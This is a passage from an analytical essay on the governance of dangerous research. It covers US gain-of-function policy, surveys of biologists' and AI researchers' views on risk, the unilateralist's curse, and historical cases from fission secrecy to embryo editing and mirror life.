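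The 2026 policy drops the list and covers any biological agent if the research could have serious enough consequences. This avoids the old gaps, but researchers had reportedly struggled to apply similar criteria under the 2025 order. The policy also bans research that meets its definition, but includes a footnote with instructions to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The supposedly absolute ban therefore requires a judgement about risks and benefits on which careful reviewers could disagree. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria and a transparent way of applying them, much as GAO had advised HHS three years earlier.

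Oversight also relied on institutions to review themselves. NIH both funded the work and decided which proposals to send up for review, so it had the same conflict of interest that critics saw in scientists. Some researchers wanted an independent agency to take over these decisions, and in March 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for an independent board. The 2026 policy replaces the funders' separate reviews with a single review body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set up that body and still make the final decision.

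Universities also keep much of the oversight work. A university proposing such research must form a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences to help the lead researcher write the assessment of risks and benefits. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposes to strengthen universities' existing biosafety committees. Local committees know the laboratories, but their members may work near the people they are judging, and their employer receives part of the grant.

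The largest gap is privately funded research. The policy requires universities that take federal life-science funds to report privately funded work of this kind every year, but an organisation that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. It must still obey the laws on handling listed pathogens, but the funding ban does not apply to it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Similarly, the NIH rule of November 2026 on synthetic DNA requires only federally funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy.

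Politics then undid much of the officials' work. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe the 2024 policy as introduced "and then quickly rescinded", after universities had spent a year preparing for it. Voters are entitled to change policy through elections, and public authority would mean little if they could not. But a president can replace an executive policy without Congress's approval, so laboratories may reasonably wait for the next version instead of investing in this one.

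A statute would last longer but be harder to correct. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) argued that oversight must be flexible because policy seldom keeps pace with science. Congress could set in law who decides, whom the rules bind and what they must publish, and let a standing body revise the technical definitions.

### The virologists' objections

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, supports oversight but argues that the 2026 policy goes too far because its broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training than prohibit the work. Segal's proposal would reduce accidents but would not address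 the misuse of published results.

The suspensions of 2025 are the objectors' best evidence. NIH stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen. A temporary halt for review may be reasonable, but most of these projects had been waiting well over a year by November 2026, long enough to end a young researcher's career.

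Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, denies that the dangerous experiments have been useful. In August 2026 Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research as necessary for fighting pandemics. Wain-Hobson argued in *Headwinds and harm* that they were wrong to defend the whole field when the dispute concerns only its most dangerous part. He challenged them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from that part.

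The challenge is fair, although basic knowledge often helps in ways nobody can trace to a product. GAO found that such research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement that the research poses risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The evidence on benefits is thin either way, since GAO's article search found only 11 relevant items, seven of them commentaries. This supports a narrow ban on the most dangerous experiments better than a broad one. A narrow ban gives up few uncertain benefits, and broadening it would also stop work whose value nobody disputes.

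Virologists also say that dangerous viruses arise naturally, so it is wise to learn what changes to look for. GAO describes a case from Hong Kong in 1997, when a natural mutation in H5N1 bird flu led to a deadly outbreak among people who had been near live poultry. Nobody had predicted the mutation, and the authorities stopped the outbreak by killing all the poultry in the markets and farms. They might not have been able to stop a virus that spread between people, the kind virologists most want to anticipate.

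Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the 2026 policy is intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, replies that NIH has no reason to want that, since funding such research is its job. He blames the severity of the rules on ASM, which he says defended its members' privileges when it should have been negotiating. If he is right, this is a small example of the distrust Hurlbut describes, in which a profession that resists moderate controls ends up with blunter ones. But an agency can also discourage research without intending to. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" depending on how officials apply it.

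### What officials need from researchers

A government can stop a project even when its scientists are convinced it is safe, and it can hold every laboratory to the same rule. It can also assess the combined risk from hundreds of laboratories, which no single university has reason to do. GAO has repeatedly asked for one federal body to make that assessment and to cover privately funded work in it, but by December 2025 nobody had created one.

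Officials still rely on lead researchers to make the first judgement, which is partly why Wain-Hobson approves of the 2026 policy. The review body may check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their proposals fall outside the rules. These checks can catch careless or dishonest statements, but not an unexpected result that nobody outside the laboratory was told about. A scientist who reports such a result is certain to have the project halted, whereas one who keeps quiet risks a heavy penalty only if somebody finds out. The rule therefore depends on researchers who would report a result even though it would halt their project, and on colleagues who would speak up if they did not.

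The 2026 system also leaves the public largely out. The review body will consist of officials and specialists, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and will publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The policy encourages universities to add local residents to their own committees, but it does not require lay members there or on the review body. The system therefore does more to address the complaint that researchers judge themselves than the complaint about public consent. Lay members would also depend on scientists. The Cambridge board could weigh the evidence because Harvard biologists were willing to argue publicly against their own university. A government body that hears only from people who want the grant will have much less evidence to weigh.

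## Whether researchers see the danger and regard it as their concern

No matter who makes the rules for dangerous research, someone in the laboratory usually has to notice the danger first. Social scientists and scientific bodies have been asking researchers about this since the early 2000s. Most of their questions were about researchers' opinions, and only a few about what they had done.

### How much life scientists know about misuse

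In 2004 Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter began holding seminars for practising life scientists. Their earlier interviews suggested that British biologists had hardly thought about dual-use research, and they feared that a questionnaire would confuse people or make them defensive. They therefore took slots in departments' regular seminar series, showed slides about disputed experiments and let the audience debate them. By May 2005 they had held 25 seminars, all but one in the UK, and met several hundred people.

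One slide shown to audiences described the Australian mousepox experiment, which had alarmed biological weapons specialists four years earlier. Dando and Rappert (2005) report in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10 per cent of an audience to have heard of it.

A few participants worried that papers might give terrorists a roadmap, but nobody explained clearly how research could contribute to a biological weapon, even to reject the idea. Many said there was little point in asking whether to do an experiment, because somebody would do it sooner or later. One compared restraint to trying to stop the sun from rising. Participants often added that once a laboratory had done an experiment, every expert would soon know how, yet some defended publication by saying that it is hard to repeat an experiment from a paper. When the organisers showed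 a slide comparing spending on tropical diseases with spending on biodefence, to suggest that funders choose which science happens, the discussion tended to stop.

This evidence is informal, because Dando and Rappert inferred opinions from what people chose to say. The University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research* reports that they have since held more than 100 seminars with various partners, in countries including the United States, South Africa, Japan, Uganda and Ukraine. *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion* (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024) still describes awareness among life scientists as low. Dando contributed to both the seminar work and the 2024 paper, so their findings are not independent.

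Universities had given biologists little chance to learn about biosecurity. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) describes a survey of 142 life-science degree courses in Europe, only three of which offered a biosecurity module, and it was optional in all three. In Japan, 17 of the 24 people who answered follow-up questions about their courses did not know the term "dual use" as applied to the life sciences. But 94 of 197 Japanese courses covered the use and misuse of science in some form, so a person may know about the danger without knowing the term.

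In 2007, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran the largest survey of life scientists on this subject. They approached 10,000 of the association's members. About a fifth replied, and 16 per cent of those considered their own research dual-use. *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009) reports that fewer than half of this group thought their work fell into any of the seven categories that a federal advisory board had singled out for concern. Respondents saw some risk of a bioterrorist attack within five years, but most doubted that dual-use knowledge or techniques would help anyone carry one out. No major attack came in those five years, so respondents may have been aware of the danger and right to think it unlikely in the short term.

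### A duty that most accept in principle

Nearly all researchers say, when asked directly, that they should think about harm. In April 2013 the AAAS posted an online questionnaire for scientists, engineers and health professionals around the world, and received 2,153 usable answers. Wyndham, Albro and colleagues (2015) report in *Social Responsibility* that 95.8 per cent of respondents considered it important to take steps to minimise the risks they anticipate from their work, and 90.4 per cent to disclose those risks publicly. Of the ten duties listed, the one with the least support, at 82.4 per cent, was taking steps to prevent others from using one's research inappropriately.

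The gap fits what biologists told Dando and Rappert, since preventing an accident in one's own laboratory is a more familiar task than worrying about what a stranger might do with a published paper. But even 82.4 per cent is high, and it probably overstates how many scientists consider the duty important. Mark Frankel, who directed the AAAS programme behind the questionnaire, notes in *An empirical exploration of scientists' social responsibilities* (2015) that anyone with web access could answer, so the respondents were probably people with a special interest in social responsibility. They could also call all ten duties important without having to choose between them.

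The 2007 survey is a partial test of how far agreement goes, because it covered measures that would require different amounts from researchers. Of the respondents, 82 per cent wanted professional societies to have codes of conduct and 68 per cent supported more lectures and materials for students. Only 55 per cent agreed that institutions should make training mandatory, and a minority wanted more federal oversight. Support fell as the measures became more binding. Some respondents may sincerely have thought that federal oversight would work badly, but the same pattern would also appear if people agreed with a duty more readily when it required little of them.

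Some 86 per cent of the same respondents said that the head of a laboratory should have the main responsibility for training its staff about dual-use research and for making sure that someone had considered the implications of current work. Many of Dando and Rappert's participants seemed to see themselves as small cogs in a system they could not control. These attitudes are compatible, because a scientist can sincerely accept a duty to prevent misuse and still believe that nothing she does will prevent it, in which case accepting the duty will not change her work.

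### From opinions to conduct

In the 2007 survey, 15 per cent of respondents, or 260 people, said they had changed their behaviour because of dual-use concerns. Some had broken off collaborations, dropped projects or kept results to themselves, although no rule required it. The committee that wrote the report had expected fewer.

The 260 scientists who had changed their work are a more impressive finding than any percentage about duties, because they gave something up. But about 80 per cent of the 10,000 scientists approached never replied, and those who had changed their work had more reason than most to answer. If none of those who didn't reply had changed anything, the true share would be 2.6 per cent, but it could be anywhere above that.

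Not every change was an improvement. A few respondents described foreigners as security risks, and the committee worried that some scientists were excluding them from their laboratories for that reason. The committee's chairman, Ronald Atlas, said the changes might show that the community was acting responsibly or that it was overreacting. Excluding a colleague because of their nationality does little to make a dangerous experiment safer, and it may remove someone who would have objected to the experiment.

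The best recent evidence compares what biologists do with what they think biologists should do. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed people at a prestigious American university who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They contacted 347 people early in 2022 and received 183 responses (53 per cent). They discarded 56 because the person had finished in under four minutes or failed an attention check, which left 127.

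Each participant answered questions about one kind of risk, assigned at random. Greene and colleagues asked how often participants considered that risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their research community should. Most fell short of their own standard:

| Risk | Considered it at least as often as they thought typical scientists should | Had received training focused on it |
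|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 7 of 25 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse of materials | 2 of 31 | 13% |
| Release of information that others could misuse | 8 of 28 | 7% |

Most of the same people agreed at least slightly that considering the risk was unofficially their responsibility. The share was 71 per cent in the group asked about accidents, 82 per cent in the group asked about deliberate misuse and 93 per cent in the group asked about information. Each group had only 33 to 37 people, so the differences between these figures mean little. Only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged life scientists to consider any of the risks, and most thought that these pressures discouraged it.

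Most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, so they might reasonably have thought about danger less often than a specialist in deadly viruses. But they fell short of a standard they had set for their own research community. Their admission is more credible than a claim to take risks seriously, because people have little reason to invent it. Greene and colleagues point out that the people who ignored the invitation were probably even less engaged. The study's main weakness is its small sample from a single university.

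### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about the danger itself, and the results seem to conflict. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5 per cent or more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 people what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named an existential risk, while more mentioned malicious use, misuse, misinformation or the effect on jobs.

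The two results can both be true. If every researcher gave extinction a 5 per cent chance and a flood of misinformation a 90 per cent chance, many might still name misinformation as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues read their figure as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks receive. The figure shows what occupies researchers from day to day, but it is poor evidence that they think extinction unlikely.

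Both surveys had low response rates. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, gives a rate of 15 per cent in its *FAQ*. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, and suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. The organisers tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. They also found the same median of 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so an excess of worried volunteers cannot easily explain the result.

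O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 99,516 invitations produced 4,260 usable responses, or about 4 per cent. In this sample, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a British survey of the public, 28 per cent thought the risks were greater. Researchers may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better or because they have built their careers on it, and an opinion survey cannot separate these explanations. The responses are more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

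The most recent large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a panel instead of a mass mailing. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and after each round they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

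These numbers are less extreme than they sound, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and one bad hurricane can cost that much. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe by a much higher death toll produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. People willing to rate AI risks for three rounds are also likely to take those risks seriously. Still, specialists in the field gave these answers, so its researchers can hardly claim later that nobody warned them.

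The panel largely agreed on who should act. For nearly every risk, it gave high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and it rated the public and AI users as the most exposed to harm. Experts outside the panel also want more government involvement. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's wish for more regulation. The biologists of 2007, by contrast, mostly did not want more federal oversight and looked first to the head of the laboratory. AI experts may be right to look to companies, which decide what to train and release, but a researcher who holds the company responsible can easily conclude that she is not, even when she is the one who understands the model.

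There is less evidence on how much priority AI researchers give to safety. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 per cent put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Few people would favour an unacceptable profile, so the wording encourages the cautious answer. The result also does not show how much time, if any, those respondents had spent on safety. Some AI researchers have resigned or signed open letters, but none of these surveys gives a figure comparable to the 260 biologists who changed their own work because of a danger.

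### When careful people miss the danger

Even a researcher who is looking for danger may not see it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because when physicists fired particles at atoms, so few struck a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

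Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and soon thought of another process. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's own laboratory. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could spread by itself. Uranium turned out to behave much like this, and the first atomic bombs exploded less than twelve years after the speech. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he treated them as the only ones possible.

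A survey of nuclear physicists in 1933 would probably have found very little concern about atomic weapons, and the average view would have been badly wrong. A community can sometimes notice a danger through a single member if the others listen, as when Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg about tumour viruses. For dangers that anyone can work out by thinking about a whole field, low average awareness may therefore matter less than whether others listen to the person who sees the problem.

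The mousepox result was a different kind of failure, because the Australian team did not expect the altered virus to become deadlier. They were trying to control mouse plagues by making the mice infertile. A reviewer reading the plan would have seen a pest-control project that used a virus harmless to people. Dando and Rappert had heard, but could not confirm, that another group had earlier published rather similar results without fuss, after informing the authorities. If so, part of the danger had already been described in print when the Australian team discovered it.

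A surprise like this can happen in any laboratory, and the people who see it first are often students and postdoctoral researchers. In Greene and colleagues' survey, most participants below faculty rank said they had never or almost never considered the possibility of deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information in connection with their own laboratory.

Holding back also becomes harder once researchers have a result. On a five-point scale, Greene and colleagues' participants rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 on average while designing a study and at 3.3 while writing it up. One of the biologists at Dando and Rappert's seminars thought the mousepox team probably knew they should hold back the result but had put in so much work that they would probably publish.

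## Whether restraint lasts when others can go ahead: fission, embryo editing and mirror life

A researcher who gives up an experiment because it is dangerous controls only her own laboratory. If twenty others could do the same experiment, any one of them can undo the restraint of the rest by going ahead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a risky act will happen too often when any one of several groups can carry it out, even if every group wants what is best for everyone.

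Suppose that an experiment would do more harm than good, and that *N* groups each decide separately whether to do it. Let *p* be the probability that a group wrongly judges it safe. Each group then judges correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each group has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent with 5 groups and about 64 per cent with 20, although no group has become less careful.

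Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Likewise, if twenty groups consider an experiment, the group that does it is the one with the most favourable opinion of it, and that opinion is usually too favourable.

A halt also has to last. If each of 20 groups had a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that at least one would do so within ten years.

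These figures hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently, which scientists seldom do, because they read the same papers and often trained in the same laboratories. If all 20 groups always made the same mistake, the risk would stay at 5 per cent, as for one group. If half of each group's 5 per cent came from a mistake that everyone shares and half from mistakes of its own, the risk for 20 groups would be about 42 per cent. The formula therefore exaggerates the danger in a close-knit field, but such a field is also less likely to correct a mistake that its members share.

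### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They can start by sharing their evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If it does not, each group can ask what the experiment would probably be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1 unit, each of two groups should go ahead only if it estimates the experiment's value at more than 0.54 units. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

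Most people cannot do that calculation about a real experiment, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules. A group can follow existing laws and customs, or join the other groups in a majority vote and accept the result even if it still disagrees. If the groups cannot communicate, each can try to predict how such a vote would go. Voting works very well when mistakes are independent. If five groups each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is wrong but only about a 0.1 per cent chance that a majority is. If half of each group's chance of error comes from a mistake they all share, the vote will still go wrong at least 2.5 per cent of the time.

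*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that a fully rational group would allow for the unilateralist's curse and hold back, though people often treat the curse as a problem for everyone. Real groups will find this hard because they often cannot see who else considered an experiment and decided against it, since laboratories rarely announce what they have declined to do.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the groups able to do the experiment leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought the experiment dangerous, and the people it might harm. Bostrom and his co-authors raise both problems but don't settle them.

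The main objection is that deference can block good research along with bad. Many discoveries came from people whose contemporaries thought they were wrong. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have kept quiet. They admit that their principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes that admission as a reason to reject the principle.

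Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than harmful ones, such as Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that scholars once deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have pushed them towards a healthier level of independence. Science now rewards originality, so that excuse for acting alone may no longer apply.

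The objection is strongest where mistakes do little harm. A maverick who runs an ordinary experiment may open a new field and, if wrong, only wastes some money, so most research needs no vote. Deference makes sense when the harm would be severe and permanent. Even then, not every worried group should have a veto, because the curse would work in reverse and one mistaken group could block a safe experiment. If each of 20 groups independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe experiment dangerous, 64 per cent of safe experiments would be blocked.

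### Fission, 1939–45

In early 1939 only a few laboratories could study nuclear fission, so an agreement among physicists had a better chance than most. Leo Szilard had already patented the idea of a chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Once German chemists had split uranium, physicists had to find out whether fission released the extra neutrons that a chain reaction required. On 2 February Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was probably looking for them in his Paris laboratory. He suggested that physicists might not publish a positive result, because it could lead to bombs.

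Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and published the result in *Nature* in March. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found them too. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back his paper. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, one of Szilard's allies, cabled Paris to propose that everyone delay publication. The French team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. The Columbia group then released its own papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produced. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office that uranium might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

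Joliot-Curie stood to gain credit for a major discovery, and he and his wife Irène had narrowly missed discovering the neutron in 1932. Nobody could stop him from publishing, and Szilard, who needed everyone to agree, had no way to penalize a refusal, so one refusal ended the attempt. Joliot-Curie may also have been right that the secret was already leaking. If so, the world would have gained little from his silence, and he would have lost the credit.

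Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made a similar discovery in 1939 and at first resolved to tell nobody. Bostrom and his co-authors think it plausible that others kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and his co-authors say this triggered the British bomb project. That probably gives Rotblat too much credit, since Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to start it with a memorandum in March 1940. Still, his experience shows how little private restraint achieves when nobody else knows about it, because researchers in Paris published the same result while he kept quiet.

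The second attempt at secrecy worked much better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of the National Research Council, which asked authors to delay any that might help a weapons programme. With Germany overrunning western Europe, few physicists needed convincing. The committee also dealt with only a handful of editors, who controlled what hundreds of physicists could publish. Authors could still get credit, because journals could print the withheld papers after the war with their original dates.

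Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet project. The committee also restrained only publication. The research sped up, and secrecy helped the Americans build the bomb first.

By late 1944 Rotblat, now working on the bomb at Los Alamos, had realized that Germany had no serious bomb project. He left, and is usually described as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that many of those who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would end the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. His departure made no difference to the project, which had thousands of other staff.

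Other physicists stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. James Franck had joined the project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to senior officials. In June 1945 he chaired the committee that wrote the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The report warned that such an attack would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. Days later, a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

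In July Szilard collected 70 signatures, including his own, on the petition that Teller had declined to support. It asked President Truman to consider the moral responsibilities of using the bomb, even if Japan refused public terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the petition within official channels, and it apparently never reached Truman. In 1939 a few physicists could have delayed the spread of knowledge about fission if they had all agreed. By 1945 they had handed their work to a government that could continue without them and forbid them to speak in public.

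### Embryo editing

Editing a human embryo changes the DNA of the future child, who may pass the changes on. After Chinese researchers edited non-viable embryos in 2015, scientists from several countries met at a summit in Washington that December. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They said laboratory research could continue. Their statement had no legal force and did not specify who would decide when society agreed.

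Far more people could break this agreement than could have broken the physicists'. The main editing method, CRISPR, is cheap, and fertility clinics around the world handle embryos. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had not helped to invent the method, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls did not need the editing, because clinics could already safely prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. A third edited child was born the following year.

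He Jiankui had expected a Nobel Prize, according to Noema, but he met almost universal condemnation. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and gave two of his colleagues lighter sentences. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, and some had argued against the plans, but none made public what they knew. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar and chaired the 2018 Hong Kong summit where the case came to light, called it a failure of self-regulation.

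Governments had more power to prevent a second case. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant them, but the health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. A survey published in 2020 found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials involving such pregnancies. The ban is a clause in spending laws, so Congress must keep renewing it.

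Scientists disagreed about whether to go further. In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, called in *Nature* for countries to ban the clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its society broadly agreed. Baltimore and others resisted the word "moratorium" because they feared a formal ban would be hard to lift. But the 2018 births had shown that scientists could interpret a general warning in very different ways.

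In May 2025 three organisations concerned with cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that treat existing patients. Another scandal over edited babies could harm those companies, because the public might not distinguish their treatments from embryo editing.

By the end of that year, start-ups were raising money for the forbidden use. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio had similar aims. Preventive said it would not try to create a child until research had shown the method was safe. Such a company could greatly help the few couples who cannot otherwise have a healthy child of their own. But investors eventually want a product, and a company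 that cannot sell one in its own country can look for a country with weaker rules.

He Jiankui had mostly fame to gain, and prison effectively countered that incentive. A company might gain a lasting business, and several founders can share the risk, with support from lawyers and investors. Restraint lasted reasonably well between 2019 and 2025, partly because few people had a strong financial reason to abandon it.

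### Mirror life

The 2019 mirror-cell team was pursuing a scientific goal rather than a product. Kate Adamala told Noema that anyone who could make a mirror cell would understand every step needed to make life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that early enthusiasts thought a mirror organism would be safe because it would be isolated from the rest of life.

Adamala says that nobody told her to stop and that her change of mind was "very gradual". By 2024 she was helping to lead the effort to warn people about mirror life. Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid (2024) and 35 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report, and invited others to find mistakes in it. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist who worked on the report, told Noema that he would have been glad if someone had found an error that meant there was no danger,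 but nobody had.

The group then sought support beyond its own field. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts on mirror life. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists later meetings at the Carnegie Endowment in May, in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the group's recommendations that September. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on regulation held the same month by Japanese researchers trying to build cells from scratch.

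The warning has not reached everyone whose work might matter. In October 2025 Adamala gave the only talk on mirror life at a synthetic biology event in Paris that drew some 5,000 visitors. The chair asked the people who had chosen to attend what they knew about the subject, and most had heard the term "mirror life" only briefly or not at all.

#### Scientists who doubt the danger or the remedy

The biochemist Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas thinks a mirror organism would do badly in our world because it would face fierce competition and find little to eat. Oehm replies that some nutrients have no mirror form, and that an organism with few enemies could spread even if it grew slowly. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026),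 he points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also expects some existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others.

Mirror antibiotics depend on the immune system to help clear an infection, so they would help less than Perrin suggests if it responded poorly, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues. They would also do nothing for wild animals and plants. *Microbial Primer* concludes that neither better laboratories nor better treatments would make the risk acceptable. But nobody can test these claims fully without making the organism, and experts at the British meeting noted that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. This makes the condition for lifting the halt hard to meet, although some groups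 are funding safer studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

Uncertainty about the danger is a weak reason to make a mirror bacterium, because there are few reasons to want one. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the US advisory board on biosecurity, proposes asking first whether an experiment would solve a problem that seriously threatens humanity. Hardly anyone claims that making a mirror bacterium would. Even people who doubt the danger mostly argue about how much other research the halt should cover and how much attention the issue deserves. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, fears that warnings about a hypothetical organism distract from real threats and will make people less willing to listen to later warnings.

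#### Where to stop

The hardest practical dispute is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for use as drugs. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for a decade and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away. He has also warned against hasty bans. John Glass thinks building one would substantially shorten the time needed to make mirror life, usually estimated at 10 to 30 years.

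Oehm does not want the line drawn just before the final step, because a small violation would then be enough to cause disaster. An earlier line would leave room for mistakes but stop more of the useful work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a living or synthetic cell. That condition would bind only the people who agreed to it. Once they published their method, others could take the next step, and the number of groups in the formula would grow.

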